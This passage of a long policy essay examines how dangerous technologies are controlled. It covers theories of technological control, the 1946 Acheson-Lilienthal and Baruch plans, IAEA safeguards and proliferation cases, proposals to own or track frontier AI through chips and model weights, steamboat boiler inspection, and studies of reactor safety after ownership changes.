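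Winner's most famous example has held up less well. He repeated a biographer's claim that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parkways, ordered low bridges to keep out buses and the poor and Black people who rode them. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* notes that later research discredited the story, though not the evidence of Moses's prejudice. Winner's weak claim depends more on the height of the bridges than on the motive, since a bridge too low for a bus stops it whatever the builder intended.

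His stronger claim is that some technologies *require* a particular arrangement of power, rather than merely being compatible with one. Many advocates of solar power, for example, thought it was compatible with local democracy. His clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that only a rigid chain of command can manage it, under any kind of government.

Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about ownership in 1872. Even if a revolution gave the cotton mills to the workers, he reasoned, the spinning would have to keep pace with the steam engine, so the workers would still have to arrive on time and obey whoever coordinated them. Engels called the machinery of a big factory more despotic than small capitalists had ever been. If he was right, a change of owner would leave much of the working day as it was. Winner left the question open, and mentioned worker-managed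 plants in Yugoslavia and car assembly teams in Sweden as possible evidence that factories can run differently.

Even for nuclear weapons, the strong claim covers only part of the hierarchy. The weapons require a chain of command, but they do not determine who is at the top or how that person got there. American presidents and Soviet leaders both commanded nuclear weapons through strict chains of command, but only the presidents had to win elections.

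Nuclear power makes demands on institutions too. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described them in a 1972 article in *Science*, "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy". He supported nuclear power but called it a Faustian bargain. Society would get a practically inexhaustible source of energy, and in return it would need more vigilant and longer-lasting institutions than it was used to. Plutonium-239 shows how long they might have to last. Its half-life is about 24,000 years, so the fraction left after a thousand years is

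2^(−1000/24,000) ≈ 0.97.

Few governments have lasted even 300 years. Weinberg hoped that burying the waste in salt would make permanent guards unnecessary. Until it is buried, somebody has to watch it. Companies can go bankrupt, so the duty tends to fall on the state. In this case, the physics of the fuel influences who ends up responsible for it.

Winner was more worried about civil liberties. He expected that if power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, the need to prevent theft would justify background checks, covert surveillance and informers, and he cited a legal study that predicted growing pressure to weaken the courts. France has recycled plutonium from its power stations for decades. It guards the shipments closely and keeps their details secret, but it remains a democracy. So far, the French record fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

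### Whether anyone was ever in control

Leveson and Chin assume that someone at some level can control a technology. Edward Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, disagrees: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee has been an engineer for 40 years and used to think of the software he wrote as his own creation. He now thinks technology evolves much as species do, and that engineers only supply the mutations.

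Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, and badly made boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea in effect determines which designs survive. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. He blames the failure of privacy laws on the assumption that changing companies' behaviour would be enough, when users give up their privacy even after a warning. He thinks governments can only nudge technology, for example by educating its users.

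Lee makes a good case that nobody planned the whole course of software. But his argument has little bearing on individual machines, and the regulating system of a CANDU reactor does hold the power near its target. Lee's disagreement with Chin and colleagues is also partly about words. His nudges include incentives and penalties, which a delivery company in Chin and colleagues' framework uses to control its drivers. Chin and colleagues also give an example of control on a global scale. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is slowly recovering.

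Some of this disagreement comes from the contrast Elkus draws in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* between Wiener and his later critics. Wiener treated control as a problem of specification. People cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do, like the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, whose enchanted broom will not stop working. The critics treated control as a political problem, because the people a machine affects want different things. Elkus quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, so it usually makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to its problems.

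Elkus also takes from Winner the bleaker possibility that people come to depend on a technology and rearrange their institutions to keep it going. Armies bought communications networks to give junior officers more freedom, but generals with video links could not resist giving orders to corporals. This supports the idea that operation and deployment are connected, but it also suggests that they would be hard to manage as a neat hierarchy.

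### Who may set the top-level goal

In a system of nested loops with levels numbered from 1 (the machine) to *n*, each level *i* acts to keep its output near a target rᵢ, partly by setting the target rᵢ₋₁ for the level below. This explains where every target comes from except rₙ, because no level above *n* sets it.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, proposes a hierarchy of this kind for AI, with ten layers that run from computer hardware to law and policy. In a simplified example, engineers adjust a model's internal numbers, *w*, to influence a measured output such as a toxicity score:

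y = cᵀw + noise.

Here *c* describes how strongly each number affects the score. The aim is to keep *y* close to a target, y*, which Perrier calls "policy-defined". The mathematics shows how to approach y* but not whose policy should define it. Perrier recognises that the upper layers must deal with economic incentives and social choice, the theory of how groups turn many preferences into one decision.

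In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described a well-known difficulty in social choice. Suppose three parties share a reactor. The first prefers making electricity to making plutonium, and plutonium to closing the reactor. The second ranks plutonium first, closure second and electricity last. The third ranks closure first, electricity second and plutonium last. Electricity then beats plutonium by two votes to one, plutonium beats closure, and closure beats electricity. If the parties vote on electricity against plutonium and put the winner against closure, they close the reactor. If they start with plutonium against closure, they make electricity. The parties' preferences do not determine rₙ, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides it.

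Those three parties at least accept each other's right to vote. A dispute over who has the right to decide is harder to represent in the diagram. Russia and Ukraine can both want the Zaporizhzhia reactors kept cool, at the same temperatures and with the same pumps. Replacing one government with the other at the top of the diagram would then change none of the targets below, yet the two countries are at war over which of them belongs there. This differs from a deadlocked parliament, which fails to set goals, because both governments can set them.

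Supporters of the third view can add another level, such as a court that decides who may set the goal. This works for the stolen truck because the police will enforce the ruling. It fails when one side rejects the court, and adding a higher court only moves the dispute to that level. Chin and colleagues write that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority" and leave the dynamics of several competing decision-makers to further work.

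The model can still represent some effects of such a dispute. When civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, for example, the loop below him stopped working. At Zaporizhzhia, Russia declared in 2022 that a Russian company ran the plant, and pressed the staff to sign new contracts. Many left or refused, and in February 2024 Russia barred those who still worked for the Ukrainian operator from the site. A diagram of nested loops would show their absence as a loss of variety, because fewer experienced people were there to respond when something went wrong, but it would show the same loss if they had been absent because of illness.

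## Can use be governed without ownership? Nuclear materials since 1946

In 1946, American officials proposed that an international body, rather than national governments, own nuclear reactors and uranium mines. They thought inspectors could never ensure that nations used their reactors only for peaceful purposes. The plan failed and governments later settled for inspection, so the eighty years since have tested whether inspection can work without international ownership.

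### The argument for owning the reactors

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts how the proposal came about. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, headed a committee on the international control of atomic energy. The committee took technical advice from a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large government-owned electricity producer. The board also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

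*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department released in March 1946, considers an agreement that would let nations run reactors for heat or power as long as they put none of the plutonium in bombs. Reactors run for these purposes still make plutonium, about 10 kilograms a year in the 40-megawatt example given earlier. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against a nation diverting it to weapons. They thought the agreement might even encourage cheating, because each nation would suspect its rivals and want a secret programme of its own.

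Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine onward and judge the owner's purpose at each stage. This would take a great many inspectors, and Wu quotes the consultants' admission that so many foreign officials would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed changing what counted as a violation. Only an international Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine uranium or run large reactors. Under this rule, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An inspector who found a national mine would not have to ask what the ore was for, because opening the mine would itself be a violation, which the report called a "red light".

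Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose nations own 100 reactors and one of them supplies a secret weapons programme. Inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that one, but they also have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. They can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false ones, so the probability that any particular alarm is correct is

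0.9/(0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 0.15.

Few governments would risk a war over a 15 per cent chance of a violation. If nations may not own reactors at all, anyone who finds a national reactor can be almost certain of a violation. Someone still has to find it, but the consultants were confident that someone would, because the work from mine to bomb was so extensive that they thought it "should be impossible to hide".

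### Why the owner should also do research

The consultants also favoured ownership because they thought a body that only policed would soon know too little to police well. In 1946 the plants that separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants pointed out that somebody might invent a compact method, and that inspectors who had never designed a plant might not recognise it. Good scientists would also be unlikely to stay in a job that consisted only of checking up on other people.

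The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority prospect for ore, design reactors and even do research on atomic explosives. As an owner, the Authority could also make its own operations easier to check. For example, it could leave a uranium deposit unmined because the output would be too hard to audit, or choose a method of separating isotopes that was easier to audit.

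The Authority would not own everything. Nations could run small research reactors, and eventually power stations, on fuel leased from it. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with an isotope that makes it hard to use in a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this part of the plan rested on a mistake. Within weeks, the consultants' own scientific advisers warned in a press release that a nation could undo the denaturing in uranium with a separation plant, which might take one to three years to build and use. The power stations the consultants had classed as safe could therefore have supplied bombs.

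The plan also assumed that uranium was scarce, which would have made the mines easy to watch. Prospectors later found it in many unexpected places. Because there were more mines to look for and the power stations were less trustworthy than assumed, the Authority would have had to inspect much more than the consultants had hoped.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch resented being treated as a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. Mining executives had told him that international ownership would be unmanageable. John Hancock, one of his advisers, added that no country would give up uranium that was a by-product of mining essential to its economy. Baruch therefore replaced ownership of the mines with "dominion" over the ore, which allowed for national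 mines under licence and inspection.

Baruch also insisted on penalties. Lilienthal's board had designed the plan to give warning. One member illustrated this by imagining that the dictator of "Ruritania" sent soldiers to seize an Authority plant. The dictator would need about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other countries would go to war and bomb the plant. Baruch feared that the warning might be as short as three months, too little time for a long debate. He proposed that the UN Security Council punish violators and that no country be able to use its veto to protect them.

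Baruch presented this plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out methods of control. The veto would stay. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs.

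The order of controls and disarmament mattered because only the United States had bombs. It would not destroy them until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union saw no reason to admit foreign managers and inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini less than a month after the talks began, which is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

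In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed most of the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. The United States could refuse to compromise because it expected to keep its monopoly for some time. Official estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

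Wu thinks the Americans relied too heavily on the technical merits of their plan and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. She also thinks they may have missed a chance in 1947, when Soviet negotiators offered to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote. Still, she doubts that any agreement was possible without a profound change in ideas about sovereignty. International ownership might have required less trust than inspection once it was running, but far more to set up.

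### American law from 1946 to 1964

While the talks were failing, Congress did at home much of what the consultants had proposed for the world. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later. It also made the commission the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough for a bomb. A laboratory could hold fissionable material with permission but could not own it. For ore, Congress required only a licence to handle it once it had left the ground.

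The commission owned the plants, but contractors such as General Electric ran many of them, so Congress required the contracts to provide for reports and "frequent inspection". The commission needed inspectors even though it owned the plants and had the American legal system behind it.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and operate reactors under licence. Under section 52, however, the government owned the enriched uranium in those reactors and the plutonium they produced.

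Government ownership did not prevent losses. In 1965, auditors could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a privately run fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Most of it had disappeared while the government still owned all such material by law. Some former officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, but investigators never proved this. Better accounting might have caught the loss earlier, whoever owned the uranium.

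In August 1964, President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended the government's automatic title to these materials (U.S. Congress, 1964). In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the necessary control. The Act continued government control of the possession, use and production of nuclear material, "whether owned by the Government or others". Power companies had to stop leasing their fuel by the middle of 1973. Private owners needed a licence, and the Atomic Energy Commission could still requisition their material in return for compensation.

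The United States thus gave up ownership and kept deployment control. No American power company is known to have tried to make a bomb with its own fuel. This is fairly good evidence that a government can control the use of a dangerous material without owning it, at least when the owners are companies within its territory. The consultants' argument was about nations, however, and a nation that breaks a treaty faces nothing comparable to the police and courts that deal with a company that defies its licence.

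### Counting the material

Governments eventually tried the system that the consultants had rejected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also accept *safeguards*, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meant to detect nuclear material being taken for weapons. The treaty lets members own uranium mines, reactors and even enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium.

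Safeguards work much like a bank audit. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. For each period, inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for*,

MUF = B + R − S − E,

where B is the amount at the beginning, R the amount received or produced, S the amount shipped out or used up, and E the amount at the end. Measurements are imperfect, so the result is rarely exactly zero where the material is a powder or a liquid.

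The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This amount allows for material wasted during manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | How soon inspectors aim to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium, still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
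| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The detection times depend on how long it would take to make each material into a bomb part. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a better design would need less.

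At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies one by one. It is much harder at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 standard errors:

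3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms,

which is 33 significant quantities. Closing the accounts more often helps, and so do cameras and seals. But for plants of this kind, the consultants' doubts about inspection still look reasonable.

For most other plants, safeguards avoid much of the difficulty that worried the consultants, because inspectors don't have to judge anyone's purpose. They check whether the material matches the accounts, and a country that can't account for its plutonium has a problem whatever it meant to do with it. Safeguards keep the consultants' idea of treating a visible fact as the violation, but that fact is now missing or undeclared material instead of ownership.

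### Five tests of the prediction

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it had never joined the NPT and the reactor was not under international inspection. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. The case provides little evidence about inspection, since there was none, but it supports the consultants' view that a promise about purpose is almost worthless. Exporting countries responded by agreeing to restrict what they sold.

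Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Thousands of people were secretly working to enrich uranium in other buildings there and at other sites. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The consultants were right that inspecting declared material would not be enough. But they had also expected a project of this size to be impossible to hide, and Iraq hid it for years. Iraq even obtained some of its uranium from a fertiliser works, which an Authority watching for mines could easily have missed.

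Iraq's main enrichment method also complicates the consultants' argument that inspectors would fall behind by failing to recognise a new invention. Iraq used an electromagnetic process from the 1940s, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned, and few experts expected anyone to revive it. The IAEA, which mostly inspects, learned from its failure, but only after a war exposed it. The agency adopted new methods, such as analysing dust for traces of undeclared work, and in 1997 it introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

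South Africa built six bombs while it was outside the NPT, using uranium it had enriched itself. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. Inspectors then used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much bomb material it had made, and found no sign that any was missing. Accounting can evidently work well when the owner cooperates. South Africa also illustrates Hancock's objection to international mines. Much of its uranium was a by-product of gold mining, so an Authority that ran every uranium mine would have been deeply involved in the country's most important industry.

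In North Korea the inspectors did raise the alarm. The government declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but in 1992 inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so more than once. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and China, which had a veto in the Security Council, opposed sanctions. A deal in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning, much more than the consultants had hoped their plan would give, but could not agree on an effective response. Baruch had worried about the same weakness when he attacked the veto.

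Iran's case best supports the argument for ownership. Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and has always described its enrichment as peaceful. It built its first large enrichment plant in secret, but after opposition groups exposed the plant in 2002, the treaty gave it a legal basis for running one under inspection. For more than twenty years afterward, other governments argued about its intentions. Under the 1946 plan, any enrichment plant in Iranian hands would have been a violation, whatever Iran intended.

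Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium on that day as 440.9 kilograms. Iran had enriched it to about 60 per cent, so measured in significant quantities the stockpile was

440.9 × 0.60/25 ≈ 10.6.

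The stockpile held enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs, though a weapons programme would normally enrich the uranium further. The IAEA can no longer establish how much of the stockpile remains or where it is.

The inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that attackers also hit nuclear sites in another war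 that began in February 2026.

The consultants' group had likewise imagined bombing the plant in Ruritania. In Iran, bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. An Authority that owned the plants would have faced a similar risk of losing track of the material, because whoever holds it can move it once fighting starts.

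Iran was still a party to the NPT in mid-November 2026, although a member of parliament had proposed leaving in September. Vetogate's Arabic report *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) quotes a member of the parliament's national security committee, who replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from more senior officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. Another lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand" in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

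The consultants were too pessimistic about the work that inspectors do. No country is known to have secretly taken a bomb's worth of material from under IAEA inspection. Governments that wanted bombs worked at undeclared sites, stayed outside the treaty or expelled the inspectors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because many countries relied on American protection and others never wanted a bomb.

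The consultants were right about a different danger, which is that a country can lawfully build up the plants and material it would need for a weapon, let inspectors count everything, and then stop cooperating. International ownership would have made those preparations illegal from the beginning, but it would not have provided a way to stop a determined government. Baruch saw that problem more clearly than the consultants did, though he never found a solution that the Soviet Union would accept.

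### Proposals to own frontier AI

Several proposals for AI resemble the 1946 plan, some closely. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop the most advanced AI, whose member states would forbid anyone else in the world to do so. The same year Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later led the British government's AI safety taskforce, suggested an "Island", a highly secure facility to which governments would confine research on AGI. Under either proposal, an advanced AI project anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

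In 2025, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a different model, based on Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The United States accepted partners but kept the largest share and the most influence. A country that is ahead in a technology is more likely to agree to these terms than to hand everything to an Authority, but its rivals have less reason to be satisfied with them, and the Soviet Union did not join Intelsat either.

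National proposals usually stop short of full ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with weapons manufacturers. Later that year a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term contracts and funding for AI companies. Governments can also build public models alongside private ones, as Swiss public universities did in 2025 with Apertus. This gives the public an alternative but doesn't restrict what anyone else may build.

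American nuclear law suggests that the US government doesn't need to own AI companies to control how they use their models. The government got Anthropic to disable two models without owning either. The better argument for public ownership is the consultants' point about knowledge. AI changes much faster than uranium enrichment, and a regulator that has never trained a frontier model may not know what to look for. But a government could gain some of that knowledge by hiring researchers from the companies and giving them access to the models, which would cost far less than buying the companies.

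### Chips, model weights and uranium ore

An international owner would need something to watch, as the Authority would have watched uranium ore. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track the specialised chips that run AI and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments have tried to do with uranium. Unlike the consultants of 1946, they expect the great powers to keep their own chips and compete with each other.

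In some ways chips would be easier to control than ore. Uranium turned out to be almost everywhere, but only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors could count them and compare the total with the manufacturers' records. Some engineers want to build location checks into the chips.

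However, inspectors cannot tell what chips are used for by counting them. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, much as a reactor can make electricity and plutonium at once, so an inspector would again have to judge purpose. Avoiding this in the way the consultants proposed would require governments to forbid anyone but the international owner to run large data centres. That would affect much more of the economy than a ban on uranium mines, because businesses everywhere depend on data centres for work unrelated to frontier AI.

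Any limit on size would also have to keep falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks as researchers find better methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need

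10,000/2⁶ ≈ 156

of the same chips in four years, for a training run of the same length. An inspectorate could find 10,000 chips far more easily than 156. The consultants faced a milder version of this problem when they warned that someone might invent a smaller enrichment plant.

Model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, are more like separated plutonium than like ore, because whoever has them can skip most of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard them against theft. But the accounting that underlies nuclear safeguards does not work for weights, because they are files that can be copied. A careful audit should reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because that amount would be missing from the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an audit of this kind would find nothing missing.

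Chips are therefore the better substitute for ore, at least for the next few years. But the consultants had an advantage that a similar plan for AI would lack, because few reactors and enrichment plants existed in 1946 and the government making the offer owned almost all of them. An international owner of AI would have to take over chips and data centres that companies in many countries have already paid for.

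## Does a change of owner or inspector change how safely a machine runs?

Ownership might affect safety even when a government controls how a machine is used, because owners decide how much to spend on maintenance and whether to stop a machine that seems faulty. Inspectors can overrule some of those decisions. Cases in which only the owner or only the inspection changed help separate the two influences. In the nineteenth century, Congress changed how inspectors dealt with steamboats, while private owners kept the boats. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's power reactors, and the same federal agency kept inspecting them. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the operator and the regulator changed together during a war, so their effects are much harder to tell apart.

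### Steamboat boilers

In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed 2,562 people. Most boats on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers had high-pressure engines, which were light, cheap and powerful. Steam at pressure p in a cylindrical boiler of diameter D, with walls of thickness t, stretches the iron with a stress of

s = pD/2t.

In a boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch plate and holding steam at 110 pounds per square inch, the stress on the plate was 110 × 42/0.5 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good iron plate broke at roughly 50,000, but a seam with a single row of rivets had only a little over half that strength, or about 28,000. The seam of a new boiler could therefore bear about three times its working stress. If corrosion ate away half the thickness of the plate, the stress doubled to 18,480. If the engineer then weighed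 down the safety valve and let the pressure rise by half, the stress reached 27,720, and the seam was close to bursting.

Boilers also burst at pressures they normally withstood. On many boats the main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The fires kept burning while the boat was at a landing, so the water level fell, and the flues that carried hot gas through the boiler overheated and weakened. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati as it set off, killing about 150 people.

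Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act that July. Owners had to submit their boilers for inspection every six months and employ skilled engineers. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and owners paid them five dollars per inspection. But Congress did not say what test the inspectors should apply or what pressure was safe, and nobody licensed the engineers. The Act also gave owners a direct reason to be careful, because if a boiler burst and someone sued, the court would presume the owner had been negligent. Explosions nevertheless remained common through the 1840s.

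In 1852 Congress replaced this system with a much stricter one for passenger steamboats. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, and the local inspectors under them received salaries instead of fees from owners. The inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, could revoke those licences, and could put a safety valve out of the crew's reach. They also had to test each boiler by filling it with water and pressurizing it. A new boiler like the one in the example could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch and was tested at 165. A boiler with half its thickness gone would probably have failed that test. The failure would have been harmless, because cold water under pressure stores far less energy than steam.

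Counts of the dead are rough because many boats kept no reliable passenger lists. Historians estimate that there were about 50 explosions and more than 1,000 deaths in the five years before the Act took effect, and about 20 explosions and a little over 200 deaths from 1854 to 1858. Deaths fell by about four-fifths and explosions by three-fifths. The number of explosions is the better measure of boiler safety, because the number of deaths depends heavily on how crowded each boat was. The drop from 50 explosions to 20 is also too large to be luck, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(50 + 20), or 8, if explosions occur independently.

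The Act probably deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. In the same years, more boats were adopting what boatmen called the "doctor", a small separate engine that ran the feed pump and kept the boilers full at landings. Builders were also learning to make better boilers. Tugs, ferries and freight boats were exempt from the Act and could have served as a comparison group, but nobody kept a good enough count of their explosions.

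The steamboats stayed in private hands throughout, so a change of owner cannot explain the improvement. Under the same private ownership, the 1838 Act had combined legal liability with weak inspection and achieved little. Liability may have failed partly because an explosion often destroyed the owner's most valuable asset, leaving little for the victims' families to collect.

Strict inspection had limits too. In April 1865, inspectors in St. Louis certified the boilers of the *Sultana*. About two weeks later one of them began to leak, and the captain, who owned a share of the boat, had a mechanic patch it quickly instead of repairing it fully. He was competing for a contract to carry Union soldiers home from Confederate prisons for a fee per man. Army officers loaded more than 2,000 people onto the boat, which had a legal capacity of 376. The boilers exploded north of Memphis, and more than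 1,100 people died. Historians still disagree about the exact cause, but the captain and the Army made the decisions about the patch and the overloading between inspections, and the inspectors had no say in either.

The federal law still did not cover factory boilers. In 1866 businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured and inspected boilers. Because the company would have to pay if a boiler it insured exploded, it had a better reason to be strict than the inspectors of 1838, who received a five-dollar fee.

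### American reactors under new owners

The reverse experiment began in the late 1990s, when many American states stopped setting the price of electricity from power stations and utilities sold their reactors to independent companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners, while others expected them to manage the reactors better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, kept the same powers over the reactors that were sold and those that were not.

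To find out who was right, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences. A simple comparison of sold reactors before and after the sale would be misleading, because the whole industry was changing. The method therefore subtracts the change at reactors that were not for sale:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (unsold after − unsold before).

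Suppose, using invented numbers, that unplanned events fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per year at reactors that were sold and from 1.4 to 0.9 at the others. The declines are 0.7 and 0.5, so the estimated effect of a sale is 0.2 fewer events per year. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. The assumption is more plausible because the sales resulted largely from state electricity policy and because Hausman adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

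She found that the sold reactors had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and that their workers were exposed to less radiation. Such events are rare, so the individual estimates are imprecise, but they held up under several versions of the analysis. She concluded that safety had not deteriorated and had probably improved.

The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman reports that Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found an increase of 10 percentage points, worth more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The two figures fit together. Fifty reactors of 0.9 gigawatts, each producing an extra tenth of its maximum output over the 8,760 hours in a year, would add

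50 × 0.9 × 8,760 × 0.1 ≈ 39,400 gigawatt-hours,

or about 39 billion kilowatt-hours. This makes the safety result more impressive, because a reactor that runs for more of the year has more time in which something can go wrong. If a reactor that used to run 80 per cent of the time now runs 90 per cent, and it has the same number of unplanned events per year, its rate per operating hour has fallen by 11 per cent.

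Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which regulators call initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found much smaller effects. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. The typical sale took place in 2001, so any improvement from better management should have had time to appear by 2007.

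The sales may have had an effect even though the result was not statistically significant. Suppose the 50 sold reactors each have about one event per year. Over seven years they have 350, and chance alone would typically move that total by √350, or about 19 events (5 per cent). Difference-in-differences combines four such totals, which roughly doubles the uncertainty to 11 per cent. The study would then reliably detect only an effect well over 20 per cent, and could easily miss a 10 per cent improvement or deterioration.

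The evidence therefore suggests that everyday safety did not decline much after the sales, and it is weak evidence that safety improved. If safety did improve, the change in legal ownership may not have been the cause. The sales also removed price regulation, and many of the buyers already ran several reactors and brought their own managers and procedures. A utility that had kept its reactor but hired one of those companies to run it might have seen a similar improvement.

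### Which repairs a profit-seeking owner makes

A competitive owner loses money whenever a reactor stops. Suppose that a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $25 per megawatt-hour after fuel costs. A six-month shutdown costs

1,000 × 4,380 × 25 ≈ $110 million.

A repair that makes such a shutdown 2 percentage points less likely is worth about $2.2 million to the owner, who will therefore pay $1 million for it. A utility that can pass most of its costs on to customers has less to gain. Hausman thinks these incentives explain why output and safety improved together.

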